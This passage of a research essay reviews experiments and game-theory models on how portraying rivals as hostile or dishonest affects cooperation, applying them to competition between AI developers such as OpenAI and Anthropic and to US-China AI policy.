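These studies compare what people think of their opponents with what the opponents think of themselves. Because people tend to describe themselves kindly, the gap could mean that they are too harsh on their opponents, too easy on themselves, or both. Waytz and colleagues allowed for this by using the word "bias" for a tendency in the answers, not a proven error.

People who attribute a rival group's violence to hatred seem less willing to compromise. In another sample of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence to hatred more than love were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and less willing to vote for a peace deal (−0.15). They were also more likely to believe that Palestinians' basic character could not change (0.27). These relationships are weak, and a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in willingness to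 negotiate. The cause could also run the other way, since someone who opposes a deal for other reasons may find hatred a convenient explanation.

The fifth study was an experiment on 331 Democrats and Republicans. Waytz and colleagues told a randomly chosen half that they could earn a $12 bonus for judging the other party's motives accurately. Without the bonus, participants rated hate as a motive of the other party at 5.27 and love at 3.89. With it, they rated hate at 4.35 and love at 4.70, reversing the usual pattern. The bonus also made them slightly more optimistic that the parties could reach agreements, but it did not significantly increase their willingness to negotiate.

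So people can think of a kinder explanation when they have a reason to try, but it is less clear that the participants believed it. They knew the researchers would compare their answers with the other party's, and could win the bonus just by guessing how their opponents would describe themselves.

*People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* reports that, across several studies, Democrats and Republicans each rated the other side as more unintelligent than immoral. An AI developer with the same habit would more readily call a rival careless or foolish than evil, which leaves more room for cooperation. Fear, however, may make people judge rivals more harshly. In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, Hughes and Stewart (2025) found that Americans who felt more threatened rated the other party more harshly but did not rate their own party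 differently.

### The devil shift

Most of these participants had little personal contact with their opponents. People who work on public policy often deal with the same opponents for years, but they can misjudge them too. In 1987 Paul Sabatier, Susan Hunter and Susan McLaughlin published a study of people involved in environmental policy at Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada. Participants judged their opponents' conduct more harshly than the wider policy community did, and also thought them more influential. The distortion grew as the two sides' beliefs moved further apart. The researchers called this tendency to exaggerate opponents' malice and power the "devil shift".

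*According to my professor anyway* (2008), a blog post about the theory, describes how this misjudgment could develop. People notice and accept evidence for their own position more easily than evidence against it, so their opponents' case looks weaker to them than it is. Eventually they conclude that anyone who relies on such poor evidence must be exaggerating or lying. If those opponents still win some arguments, people infer that they must also be powerful.

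People can easily misjudge a rival's motives in disputes about AI risk, because the evidence is incomplete and thoughtful people interpret it differently. A developer who finds the danger obvious may conclude that a rival who carries on must know about it and not care. Amodei makes this inference when he compares his rivals to tobacco companies. The inference is sometimes correct, as it was for the tobacco companies, which knew their products were harmful.

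Exaggerating a rival's power may do as much harm as exaggerating its malice. A company that does both will expect the rival to break an agreement and to gain a decisive lead by doing so. But the strength of this tendency, known as the devil shift, varies. A 2016 study of Swiss policy-making by Manuel Fischer and colleagues found that it depended on the kind of actor and the process in which the actors met.

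### What each side thinks the other thinks

People also form beliefs about how their rivals see them, which psychologists call metaperceptions. Critch's argument about enmity relies on these, because a leader who hears that a rival hates them may start to expect hostility, despite learning nothing about the rival's safety practices.

*Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts* (Lees and Cikara, 2019) reports seven experiments and a survey, with 4,282 participants in all, on how accurately people predict a rival group's reaction to what their own group does. In the first experiment, 408 Democrats and Republicans read about one party trying to change a rule at the other's expense, for instance by making a governor from the other party disclose their taxes. Some read about their own party doing this and estimated how much a member of the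 other party would dislike it. Others read about the other party doing it to theirs and rated their own dislike. Participants greatly overestimated the other party's dislike. Both parties made the error to about the same extent, and so did participants who read only about an unnamed "Party A" and "Party B". The error appeared again among 536 people chosen to match the US population.

This misjudgment did not appear in every setting. When 499 participants read about a party doing something that helped its opponents, they predicted the opponents' reactions accurately on average. In an experiment about conflicts between men and women, women overestimated how negatively men would react, but men's estimates of women were not significantly wrong. Men and women made similar guesses, but women disliked the proposals more than men did, so the men's guesses were closer to the truth.

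The error matters because participants in the survey who expected a more negative reaction from the other party were also more likely to believe that it was being purposely obstructive. A developer with the same suspicion might mistake a rival's honest objection to a testing standard for sabotage.

### Correcting the error

If the hostility is partly imaginary, telling people the truth should help. Lees and Cikara tested this with 1,122 participants. After participants estimated the other party's reaction, the researchers showed some of them its real average reaction. Those participants then rated the other party as about 4 points less obstructive on a 100-point scale than participants who saw no new information. The effect was larger for people whose estimates had been less accurate. The researchers found no remaining effect a week later, but more than a quarter of the participants had dropped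 out, so the study could have missed a small one.

Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, studied 4,741 people and found that they overestimated their opponents' support for political violence by between 245% and 442%. Mernyk and colleagues reported that correcting these estimates durably reduced participants' own support for violence by 34%. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* reviews experiments in Israel in which Jewish and Arab citizens became more opposed to violence after learning that most people in the other group opposed it too.

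Later work has cast doubt on how much corrections achieve outside a controlled survey. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that corrections had no effect when people also received competing information. This is a serious limitation because rivals in a public feud often produce competing information. An employee who reads a reassuring survey about a competitor may read a leaked memo that contradicts it the next day.

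The most thorough challenge, *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* (2024), reviewed 67 statistical tests from 12 studies and found only weak evidence that corrections work. In its own experiments on 2,846 Americans, corrections changed beliefs about the other party but had no consistent effect on dislike of it or support for violence. It also reports that the same person's beliefs about the other party often shifted by 16 to 23 percentage points from one survey to the next, while hostile attitudes stayed fairly steady. If that is right, exaggerated beliefs about opponents may be more a product of hostility than a cause of it, and correcting them would do little for cooperation. *Why partisans feel hated* notes that researchers still know little about where these beliefs come from.

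People in competition regularly overestimate their opponents' hostility. The evidence for this error is much stronger than the evidence that it can be corrected. A single correction produces a modest change at best, and the change may not last.

### From campers and voters to executives

None of these experiments involved the heads of rival companies. *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators’ Support for Undemocratic Practices* (Druckman, Kang and colleagues, 2023), a study of 531 US state legislators, probably comes closest. Legislators work alongside their opponents and have careers at stake, yet correcting their beliefs about the other party still reduced their support for undemocratic practices. Together with the Lake Tahoe study, this suggests that experience and personal acquaintance do not prevent people from misjudging their rivals.

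A negotiator's behaviour depends heavily on their bargaining position, but the other negotiator tends to attribute it to personality, according to experiments in *Misperceiving negotiation counterparts*. One reason is that each side knows too little about the other's situation. When Amodei wrote that OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon showed "who they really are", he attributed the decision to the company's character. OpenAI's need for customers and government support might also explain it. But Amodei had worked at OpenAI and knew far more about its leaders than a participant in an experiment knows about a stranger.

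Thompson and Hastie found in *Social perception in negotiation* that most negotiators began by assuming the other side's interests were completely opposed to theirs, but some discovered during the negotiation that both could gain. The boys at Robbers Cave learned useful things about each other by repairing a water supply, but not by sharing a dining hall. AI executives might likewise learn more about each other by working together on a security flaw that threatens all their companies than by attending another summit.

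Executives also have much more than $12 to gain from judging a rival correctly, since a mistake could lose them a contract or a lead. That should make their private judgements more accurate, but it won't necessarily make their public statements fairer, because an insult can be useful even if the speaker doesn't believe it.

The largest difference is that executives have evidence. Amodei's belief that Altman is dishonest rests on particular episodes, such as the disputed negotiations with Microsoft. Sutskever, who had been on the other side of the argument over the Countries Plan, later accused Altman of lying as well. They may both be biased, but their agreement is still some evidence because their grievances differ. Altman would also have good reason to think that Amodei despised him, because Amodei had called him evil in internal messages. Correcting people's beliefs about a rival's motives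 only works when those motives are better than people think.

The findings probably apply more closely to the thousands of employees who have never met the leaders of a rival company and know them mainly from headlines and office talk. Their beliefs matter if Sherif was right that leaders cannot make peace far ahead of their followers. Employees of competing developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* together, which hints that staff are less hostile than the feud suggests. Researchers could ask staff at each company what they think of the others and what they suppose the others think of them.

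## Experiments on labels, hostile expectations and cooperation

Misjudging a rival's motives matters for AI safety only if it changes what people do, since people can think badly of a rival and still cooperate with it. Experimenters can test whether it does by randomly assigning participants different descriptions of the same game, offer or partner. In many of these experiments a hostile description reduced cooperation, mainly because it changed what people expected the other side to do.

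### The name of the game

The best-known experiment of this kind used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had pairs of Stanford University students play several rounds. They told some pairs that the game was called the "Community Game" and others that it was called the "Wall Street Game". The rules and payoffs were identical. In the first round, about two-thirds of players cooperated in the Community Game and about one-third in the Wall Street Game, and a large gap remained across all rounds.

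The researchers also tested whether a player's reputation predicted their choices. Before the game, they asked dormitory staff, who knew the players, to name the students most likely to cooperate and those most likely to defect. The two groups cooperated at about the same rate. The staff had also expected the name of the game to matter much less than it did. A second experiment, with Israeli trainee pilots and predictions by their flight instructors, had similar results. The Mitchell Hamline law school's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), written for a classroom exercise, adds that most people who played under the Wall Street name ended with fewer points, individually and collectively.

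The experiment is relevant to villain framing in two ways. First, a few words changed behaviour while the incentives stayed the same, so competition alone cannot explain the difference. Second, people who knew the players personally put too much weight on character, as an executive might when judging a rival's character from one business decision. However, the name described the situation, not the other player, so it is more like calling AI development a race than calling a competitor evil.

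### Why a name changes behaviour

A game's name might change players' preferences, making them greedier or more generous, or it might change only their beliefs about what the other player will do. If hostile language between AI companies works through beliefs, a company could undo the damage by giving its rival reliable information about its plans.

In 2012 Tore Ellingsen and colleagues published an experiment that tested whether a game's name changes players' desire to cooperate or their expectations of each other. Players cooperated more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game" when both chose at the same time. In another version, only one player controlled their own move, so the name could not affect what the other player did. The difference in cooperation disappeared, although it should have remained if the word "community" made people want to cooperate. The difference also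 disappeared when one player moved first and the other saw the move before responding.

Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011), in *Do People Care about Social Context*, ran a similar test using the dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other receives a share. The name of the game made no difference there either, which again suggests that labels affect behavior through beliefs.

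These results make sense if many people are conditional cooperators. *Friend or Foe* (Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White, 2004), a study of television game show contestants, described such people as preferring to cooperate with cooperative partners and to punish the rest. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game for two conditional cooperators, because each wants to cooperate if confident enough that the other will. Each player can infer from a friendly name that the other has probably heard something encouraging, and an unfriendly name has the opposite effect.

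But labels do not always have the expected effect. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players in a repeated game contributed significantly more to their group when it was called the Wall Street game than when it was called the Community game. The difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them. This supports the explanation that labels act through beliefs, but it also means a label's effect depends on what people infer from it. Some players in this experiment moved after others, so taking turns does not always remove a label's effect. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports mixed results for labels and finds that both preferences and beliefs predict how much people contribute.

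The label "evil" is less ambiguous than "Wall Street", and few listeners would take it as a sign that a company will cooperate. But they might still disagree about what to do, since someone who hears that a rival is dangerous may try to outrun it or try harder to negotiate limits.

### Offers from an opponent

A rival's reputation can undermine its offer to cooperate through reactive devaluation, the tendency to rate a proposal lower because an opponent made it. Lee Ross, who worked on the Wall Street Game, and Constance Stillinger identified this tendency in the late 1980s. Ross set out the argument at length in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995).

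During the Cold War, Stillinger and her colleagues stopped pedestrians in the United States and described a plan for drastic cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. They varied only the supposed author. When they named President Ronald Reagan, 90% of people thought the plan favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The share was 80% when they named a group of policy analysts and 44% when they named the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

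Compared with naming the analysts, a rough neutral baseline, naming the American president raised approval by 10 percentage points and naming the Soviet leader lowered it by 36. Distrust of the opponent therefore explains far more of the gap than loyalty to the home side. However, the analysts were presumably American, so they may not have been fully neutral.

In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002), Israeli Jews rated a peace plan written by Israel's government less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to that government. In another study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan less favourably when they believed it came from the other side.

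The effect also depended on how much people distrusted the supposed author. When the researchers attributed a proposal to Israel's then-dovish government, Arabs and Jewish hawks saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. Villain framing that makes people more hawkish about a competitor should also make them more suspicious of its offers.

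A neutral sponsor may make a rival's proposal easier to accept. In an earlier study by Ifat Maoz, readers judged a compromise more favourably when a news report presented it as an American appeal than when the report presented it as a Palestinian one. AI companies could ask a standards body to publish a testing rule that one of them had drafted, but a rival that later discovered who wrote it might feel deceived.

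### When discounting an offer is reasonable

Reactive devaluation can be reasonable, because the source of an offer can be evidence of its value. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that people who are unsure what a proposal is worth can reasonably consider who supports it. An opponent has usually studied its own interests carefully, so if those interests conflict with yours, its enthusiasm suggests the proposal may be bad for you.

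Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large the discount should be. Suppose a company believes with probability *p* that a proposed testing rule would benefit it. Let *g* be the chance that its rival would propose the rule if it did benefit the company, and *b* the chance that the rival would propose it if it did not. Once the rival has proposed the rule, the probability that it benefits the company is:

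*pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose a company is 50% confident that a rule is beneficial, then learns that a rival proposed it. If the company thinks the rival would propose a beneficial rule 20% of the time and a harmful one 60% of the time, its confidence should fall to 25%. But if the rival also fears an accident, it has its own reasons to propose rules that help everyone. If the company therefore thinks the rival would propose a beneficial rule 50% of the time, and a harmful one still 60% of the time, its confidence should fall only to about 45%.

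Villain framing lowers *g*. A company that believes its rival wants only to harm it will set *g* close to zero and reject nearly everything the rival offers. Urging the company to be more rational would not help, because it is already reasoning correctly from its beliefs. It would need better evidence about the rival's aims, or a proposal whose effects it could assess without relying on the rival.

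The discount becomes a bias when people apply it to something they can judge for themselves. If a company's own engineers have read every clause of a rule and worked out what it would cost, knowing who wrote it should add little to their assessment. Authorship should matter more when the wording is vague, since the author may later insist on a self-serving interpretation. A rule requiring "adequate testing" leaves more room for this suspicion than one that specifies the tests and the pass marks. In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined how people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on who they think wrote it.

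The pedestrians in the Cold War study could hardly have worked out the strategic effects of a disarmament plan on the street, so it was probably sensible for them to value the plan somewhat less when it was attributed to an opponent. The same goes for many participants in the Israeli studies. The experiments establish that people value an offer less when it is attributed to an opponent, but not how much of that reduction is irrational.

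### How an expectation of hostility comes true

Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski (1970) identified a reason why a false belief about a rival may persist even when the two sides deal with each other often. They asked students whether they wanted to play a prisoner's dilemma cooperatively or competitively, then paired them. Students who had chosen to cooperate soon began to defect against competitive partners, because otherwise they would have kept losing. The competitive players then judged these partners to be competitive too, and mostly failed to see that they had caused the behaviour themselves.

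Kelley and Stahelski concluded that cooperative people learn that others vary, because they meet both cooperative and competitive people, while competitive people come to believe that nearly everyone is like them. Later studies found mixed support for this broader claim. The students also chose their own goals, so those who competed may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Mark Snyder and William Swann (1978) avoided that problem by assigning the expectation at random. Pairs of men competed in a test of reaction time in which each could disrupt his opponent with bursts of unpleasant noise. Before the contest, the researchers told one man in each pair either that his opponent was hostile or that he was not. Men who expected a hostile opponent used more noise against him, and the opponent, who did not know about the label, came to behave in a more hostile way himself, responding with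 more noise.

Each of the labelled men then played against a new partner who had heard nothing about him. The researchers had earlier encouraged some of the men to see their use of noise as an expression of their own personality, and others to see it as a response to their opponent. Only men in the first group carried their hostility into this second contest.

This experiment is the most direct laboratory model of villain framing described so far, because the experimenters varied a description of the rival's character and measured behaviour on both sides. It includes each step in Critch's argument about enmity. A third party's statement changes what one side expects of the other, which leads to a hostile act and then a hostile reply. Similarly, an AI company that believes its rival will exploit any weakness might withhold a warning about a dangerous flaw. If the rival found out, it might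 withhold its own warnings, and the first company would take this as proof that it was right.

People do not always become what others expect. In 1984 Swann and Robin Ely reported that people who were sure of their own character tended to change the other person's mind about them. The leaders of frontier developers usually seem sure of themselves. But a rival's conduct can still push a confident company into secrecy, even if the company doesn't think of itself as secretive, just as the cooperative students were pushed into defecting.

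### Favouring insiders and harming outsiders

Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu (2014) combined many experiments on whether people cooperate more with their own group than with another. On average, people cooperated more with their own group, by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.32). If someone picked one decision towards an insider and one towards an outsider at random, the decision towards the insider would be more generous about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism.

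The difference was 0.42 in games where each person's earnings depended on what the others did, and 0.19 where one person simply gave something to another. It was also larger when people chose at the same time than when they took turns. As with the game labels, this suggests that much of the difference comes from what people believe others will do. People expect members of their own group to return a favour, and they rely on that expectation most when they cannot see what the other person has done.

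Balliet and colleagues also compared insiders and outsiders with strangers whose group the participants did not know. Participants cooperated more with insiders than with these strangers, but not clearly less with outsiders. The gap between insiders and outsiders therefore came mainly from extra cooperation with insiders.

Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008) tested whether people give up money to help their own group or to harm another. Members of small groups could keep their money, pay into a fund that helped only their own group, or pay into one that helped their group by the same amount and also took money from the other group. Most of those who paid chose the fund that took nothing from the other group.

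For AI companies, the absence of hatred is only partly reassuring. Companies that favour their own side may still show restraint in a race as long as nobody wants to hurt a competitor, although in a close race even helping one's own side can leave the other worse off. Sharing information requires more, because a company has to take on some burden to help an outsider. Employees who merely care more about their colleagues than about a rival's customers may never send the warning. Villain framing can hardly cause that failure, so removing it would not fix the problem.

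Tim Wildschut and colleagues (2003) reviewed 130 comparisons of individuals and groups playing the same kinds of games and found that groups were generally more competitive. The researchers explained this by greater fear, since members expect another group to exploit them, and greater greed, since members can support one another in taking advantage of outsiders.

The gap widened when the conflict of interest was severe and when members had to reach a joint decision. Both conditions apply to a leadership team deciding whether to delay a model. The gap was smaller against an opponent programmed to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Groups presumably gain nothing by exploiting such an opponent and have less to fear from trusting it. If groups compete partly out of fear, villain framing, which increases fear, could do more damage between companies than between individuals.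 Wildschut and colleagues did not test this.

### Descriptions of rival countries

Survey experiments have come closer to real rivalries by describing actual countries. In the largest relevant one, *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade*, Schweinberger (2022) surveyed 4,181 people in the United States and China in November 2020. Each read about a possible trade agreement with another country. Respondents were randomly told that the country had a history of keeping its promises, that it had a history of not keeping them, or nothing about its history. The text also varied whether the country was an ally, an adversary, the other surveyed country or unnamed. In every version, the country had pledged to honour the new agreement.

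Among Americans, a history of broken promises lowered average support for the agreement by about 30% compared with no history, while a history of kept promises raised it by much less. The effects went in the same directions among Chinese respondents but differed less in size. People in both countries also rated a promise-breaker as less trustworthy, which fits the idea that a description affects cooperation by changing what people expect.

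When the text gave no history, Americans were significantly more willing to sign with an ally than with China. When it described broken promises, their willingness did not differ significantly between an ally, an adversary and China. A reputation for dishonesty seems to have cancelled the advantage of being a friend. In another experiment, in which people chose between two agreements, broken promises about military affairs or human rights also reduced Americans' support for a trade deal. An accusation in one field can therefore affect cooperation in another. For example, a quarrel between AI companies over advertising might make their staff doubt a promise about safety testing.

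The text described a pattern of conduct and never called the country evil, so the experiment tested the mildest form of an accusation of dishonesty. It also measured opinions that had no consequences for the respondents. If the partner has broken its promises, lower support is a sensible response.

There is less evidence on AI itself. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report, describes an experiment that randomly assigned Americans to read different arguments about an AI arms race with China. One was that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. Another, which included a quote from Musk, was that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. A third included a quote from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether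 it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it lost some of its advantage.

Most of the messages had little effect. The nationalist argument did not significantly reduce support for cooperation. The only clear effect came from the warning about war, which lowered agreement with more military investment by 27%. Many people saw no contradiction between competing and cooperating, and their answers about one were almost unrelated to their answers about the other (a correlation of −0.05). But everyone in the experiment, including those who saw no further argument, had first read that an arms race was beginning. None of the messages accused China of bad character, so the weak results provide little evidence about villain framing.

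*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on LessWrong, describes a small pilot experiment that portrayed a rival as deceptive. The participants were 42 members of an online group for the site's readers. About half first imagined being the US president during a crisis in which China's AI had begun to improve itself and China was deliberately obscuring what it was doing. Advisers in the scenario recommended a military strike, and 38% of that group authorised it. All participants then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China over the next hundred years.

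People who had read the scenario gave higher estimates for all four. They put the chance of mutual inspections at 28%, against 23% in the other group, and the chance of a mutual pause at 19%, against 13%. The difference was barely statistically significant when the four questions were combined (*p* = 0.040). The participants may have thought that a frightening crisis would lead governments to negotiate. But they were predicting cooperation, not saying whether they wanted it, and the scenario changed the danger as well as the description of China. A similar scenario did not significantly change attitudes to cooperation among 40 people in the United States.

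Other surveys suggest that people can be suspicious of a rival and still support safety. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans rated their concern about China leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Yet Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Neither survey randomly varied how it described China. By contrast, Singer's *Public Opinion and National Security* (2024) finds that people become more willing to bear economic costs when they face technological competition from an adversary, and this willingness could help to sustain a race.

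No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of villain framing on AI cooperation. Such an experiment would describe the same rival developer or country neutrally to some people and as reckless, dishonest or evil to others, then measure their support for cooperating with it. The case for an effect in AI therefore depends on experiments on other subjects.

### From participants to companies

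Those experiments are fairly good evidence that words have a causal effect on individuals. Students in a game, pedestrians judging a treaty and men in a noise contest all responded to words that experimenters had chosen. How strongly words affect a company depends on what its decision-makers already know and can observe.

Players in the Wall Street Game had little information besides the game's name, but Altman and Amodei probably learn very little from another insult. A new label should matter more between companies that are in different countries and have little direct contact. It should also matter more when a company's confidence is close to the threshold at which cooperation becomes worthwhile, because a small change in belief can then reverse its decision.

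Of the forms of safety cooperation, restraint in a race seems most vulnerable to villain framing when companies must decide whether to slow down without seeing what the others are doing. Like players who choose simultaneously, they have to rely on their beliefs about each other. Verification would bring them closer to the version of the game in which one player sees the other's move, where Ellingsen and colleagues found that the game's name no longer mattered. Information sharing is harder to protect in this way, because the company that sends the first warning takes its risk before it can see any reply.

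Companies also have lawyers, contracts and a great deal of money at stake, which can make them more careful than volunteers. But the results of Wildschut and colleagues give a reason to expect groups to be warier of one another than individuals are. The effect on companies could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect measured in the laboratory.

Joint standards offer a partial real-world test of reactive devaluation. In September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, although Amodei had accused him of lying only months before. Any devaluation was therefore too weak to make Altman reject the idea in public. But Amodei had moved first and made clear what he was offering, and the proposer's reputation should matter least under those conditions.

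## Models of how enmity and distrust affect a technology race

In experiments, a hostile description can change what people expect of each other. Whether that ends cooperation depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. Game theorists study such questions with models that reduce a race to a few choices and put numbers on the outcomes. In these models, villain framing can make a company think a rival is less likely to match its restraint. It can also make the rival's victory look worse, so that the company takes more risks to prevent it. Accusing a rival of dishonesty probably has mostly the first effect, and accusing it of having evil aims probably has mostly the second.

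### How much confidence restraint requires

Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) begins with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay does better to take the rabbit. The stag hunt is the standard example of an assurance game.

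Suppose two AI companies face a similar choice, with these payoffs to one of them:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will restrain itself. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is worth at least as much as racing when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* is at least 2/3.

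This threshold makes the effect of villain framing very uneven. If a series of accusations lowers *p* from 0.8 to 0.5, the value of restraint falls from 3.2 to 2 and the value of racing only from 2.8 to 2.5, so the company starts to race. A fall from 0.95 to 0.8 doesn't change the company's choice, because restraint is still worth more (3.2 against 2.8), but it narrows the margin, so the next accusation may matter more. The lack of visible damage from earlier accusations is therefore weak evidence that another will be harmless.

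Listeners can also learn about an accuser from the accusation. Jervis pointed out that a hunter who voices doubts about the others makes them fear that he is about to leave the hunt. That fear makes them more likely to leave, which gives him more reason to leave too. Similarly, when an executive says that a rival will never slow down, the rival can infer that the executive's company is preparing to race, even if the rival neither takes offense nor believes the charge.

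Jervis advised states that want cooperation to show that they expect it. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he also assured President Kennedy that the Soviet Union understood it could not successfully attack the United States. This assurance gave the Americans less reason to strike first.

The threshold can also move. It equals what a company loses by restraining itself while its rival races (2 − 0 = 2), divided by the sum of that loss and what it gains by restraining itself when its rival does too (4 − 3 = 1). Jervis argued that extreme differences in values make being exploited more harmful. If villain framing convinces a company that losing to this rival would be terrible, its payoff from restraining alone might fall from 0 to −2, which would raise the threshold to 4/5. A company with a confidence of 0.75 would then stop restraining itself,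 even though it trusted its rival as much as before.

Inspection has the opposite effect. If the company could detect cheating early enough to catch up, restraining alone might be worth 1.5, and a confidence of 1/3 would be enough.

The exact figures come from invented payoffs, but a threshold exists whenever each side likes mutual restraint best and would rather race than be the only one holding back.

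### When trust is not enough

If racing alone has a payoff of 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is now worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* at every value of *p*. Even a company certain that its rival will hold back gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back, so trust alone cannot produce restraint in a single round of this game. The payoffs have to change. A penalty of more than 2 for racing, for example, would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. Lowering trust through villain framing does no harm here because both companies would race anyway, but the framing could make a penalty harder to negotiate.

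Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when a race between two countries has this form. In their model each country develops AI at a normal or an accelerated pace, and one of them always reaches AGI first. The winner receives *A* and the other country receives a smaller amount, *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of winning. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

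(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game if the left side is smaller than *c*. The left side is the extra chance of winning that a country gains by accelerating, multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose. From the same payoffs one can calculate the confidence that restraint requires, which is the left side divided by *c*.

Villain framing lowers *B* by making coming second look worse. Suppose *A* is 10, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 1.5. If a country thinks coming second is worth 6, it needs to be 53% confident that its rival will keep to the normal pace before it will do the same. If hostile portrayals of the rival reduce that value to 4, it needs to be 80% confident. At a value of 1 the required confidence is 120%, so no amount of trust is enough to sustain cooperation, and the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

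*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, concludes instead that how bad it would be to lose has no bearing on whether to break a mutual pause. In its model, nobody gets superintelligence if both sides pause, and a side that builds alone is sure to finish first, so the side that breaks the pause cannot lose to its rival. The decision depends on the chance of "doom", meaning that the AI escapes control, and on how bad doom is compared with victory. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a chance of doom above 10% makes the race a stag hunt, in which neither side gains by breaking a mutual pause. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

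Fear of the rival still matters in this model, because the worse losing seems, the more confident each side must be that the other will pause before pausing is its better choice. In one example, the chance of doom is 20%, and doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, each side needs to be 44% confident that the other will pause. If losing is five times as bad, each needs to be 71% confident.

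Which model fits better depends on what restraint means. If companies only slow down, somebody still finishes first, and the model by Abraham and colleagues fits better. A complete ban on superintelligence is closer to the post's model. Enmity could not turn that situation into a prisoner's dilemma, but it could still prevent agreement.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, started from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and revised its payoffs. They lowered the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the danger, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead in AI might not bring domination. Mutual restraint is also worth 3, and restraining alone is worth 0. They concluded that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With these payoffs, however, restraint is only as good as racing if a country is certain that its rival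 will also hold back, and it is worse if there is any doubt.

Their stronger argument is that a country's own choice influences its rival's. Suppose the rival is 80% likely to hold back if the country does, but only 50% likely if the country races. Restraint is then worth 2.4 and racing is worth 2. Villain framing undermines this argument because it portrays the rival as certain to behave badly whatever others do. A country that believes this will assign the same low figure to both probabilities and race, which may start the race it expected.

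### How enmity reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how much safety to give up for speed, whereas the models discussed so far treat safety as a choice between two speeds. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

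Each team also has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The follower then has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The result is safe with probability *s*, and the follower values a safe result at 1 − *e*, so it expects *s*(1 − *e*).
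- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It then wins, and expects roughly *s* − *D*.

The follower stays behind if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose any safety level up to *D*/*e*, or up to 1 if *D*/*e* is larger, without tempting the follower to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The table applies it to a lead of 0.2. The last column shows the average over all possible leads, using their formula for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

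| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety, lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster, lead of 0.2 | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 35% |

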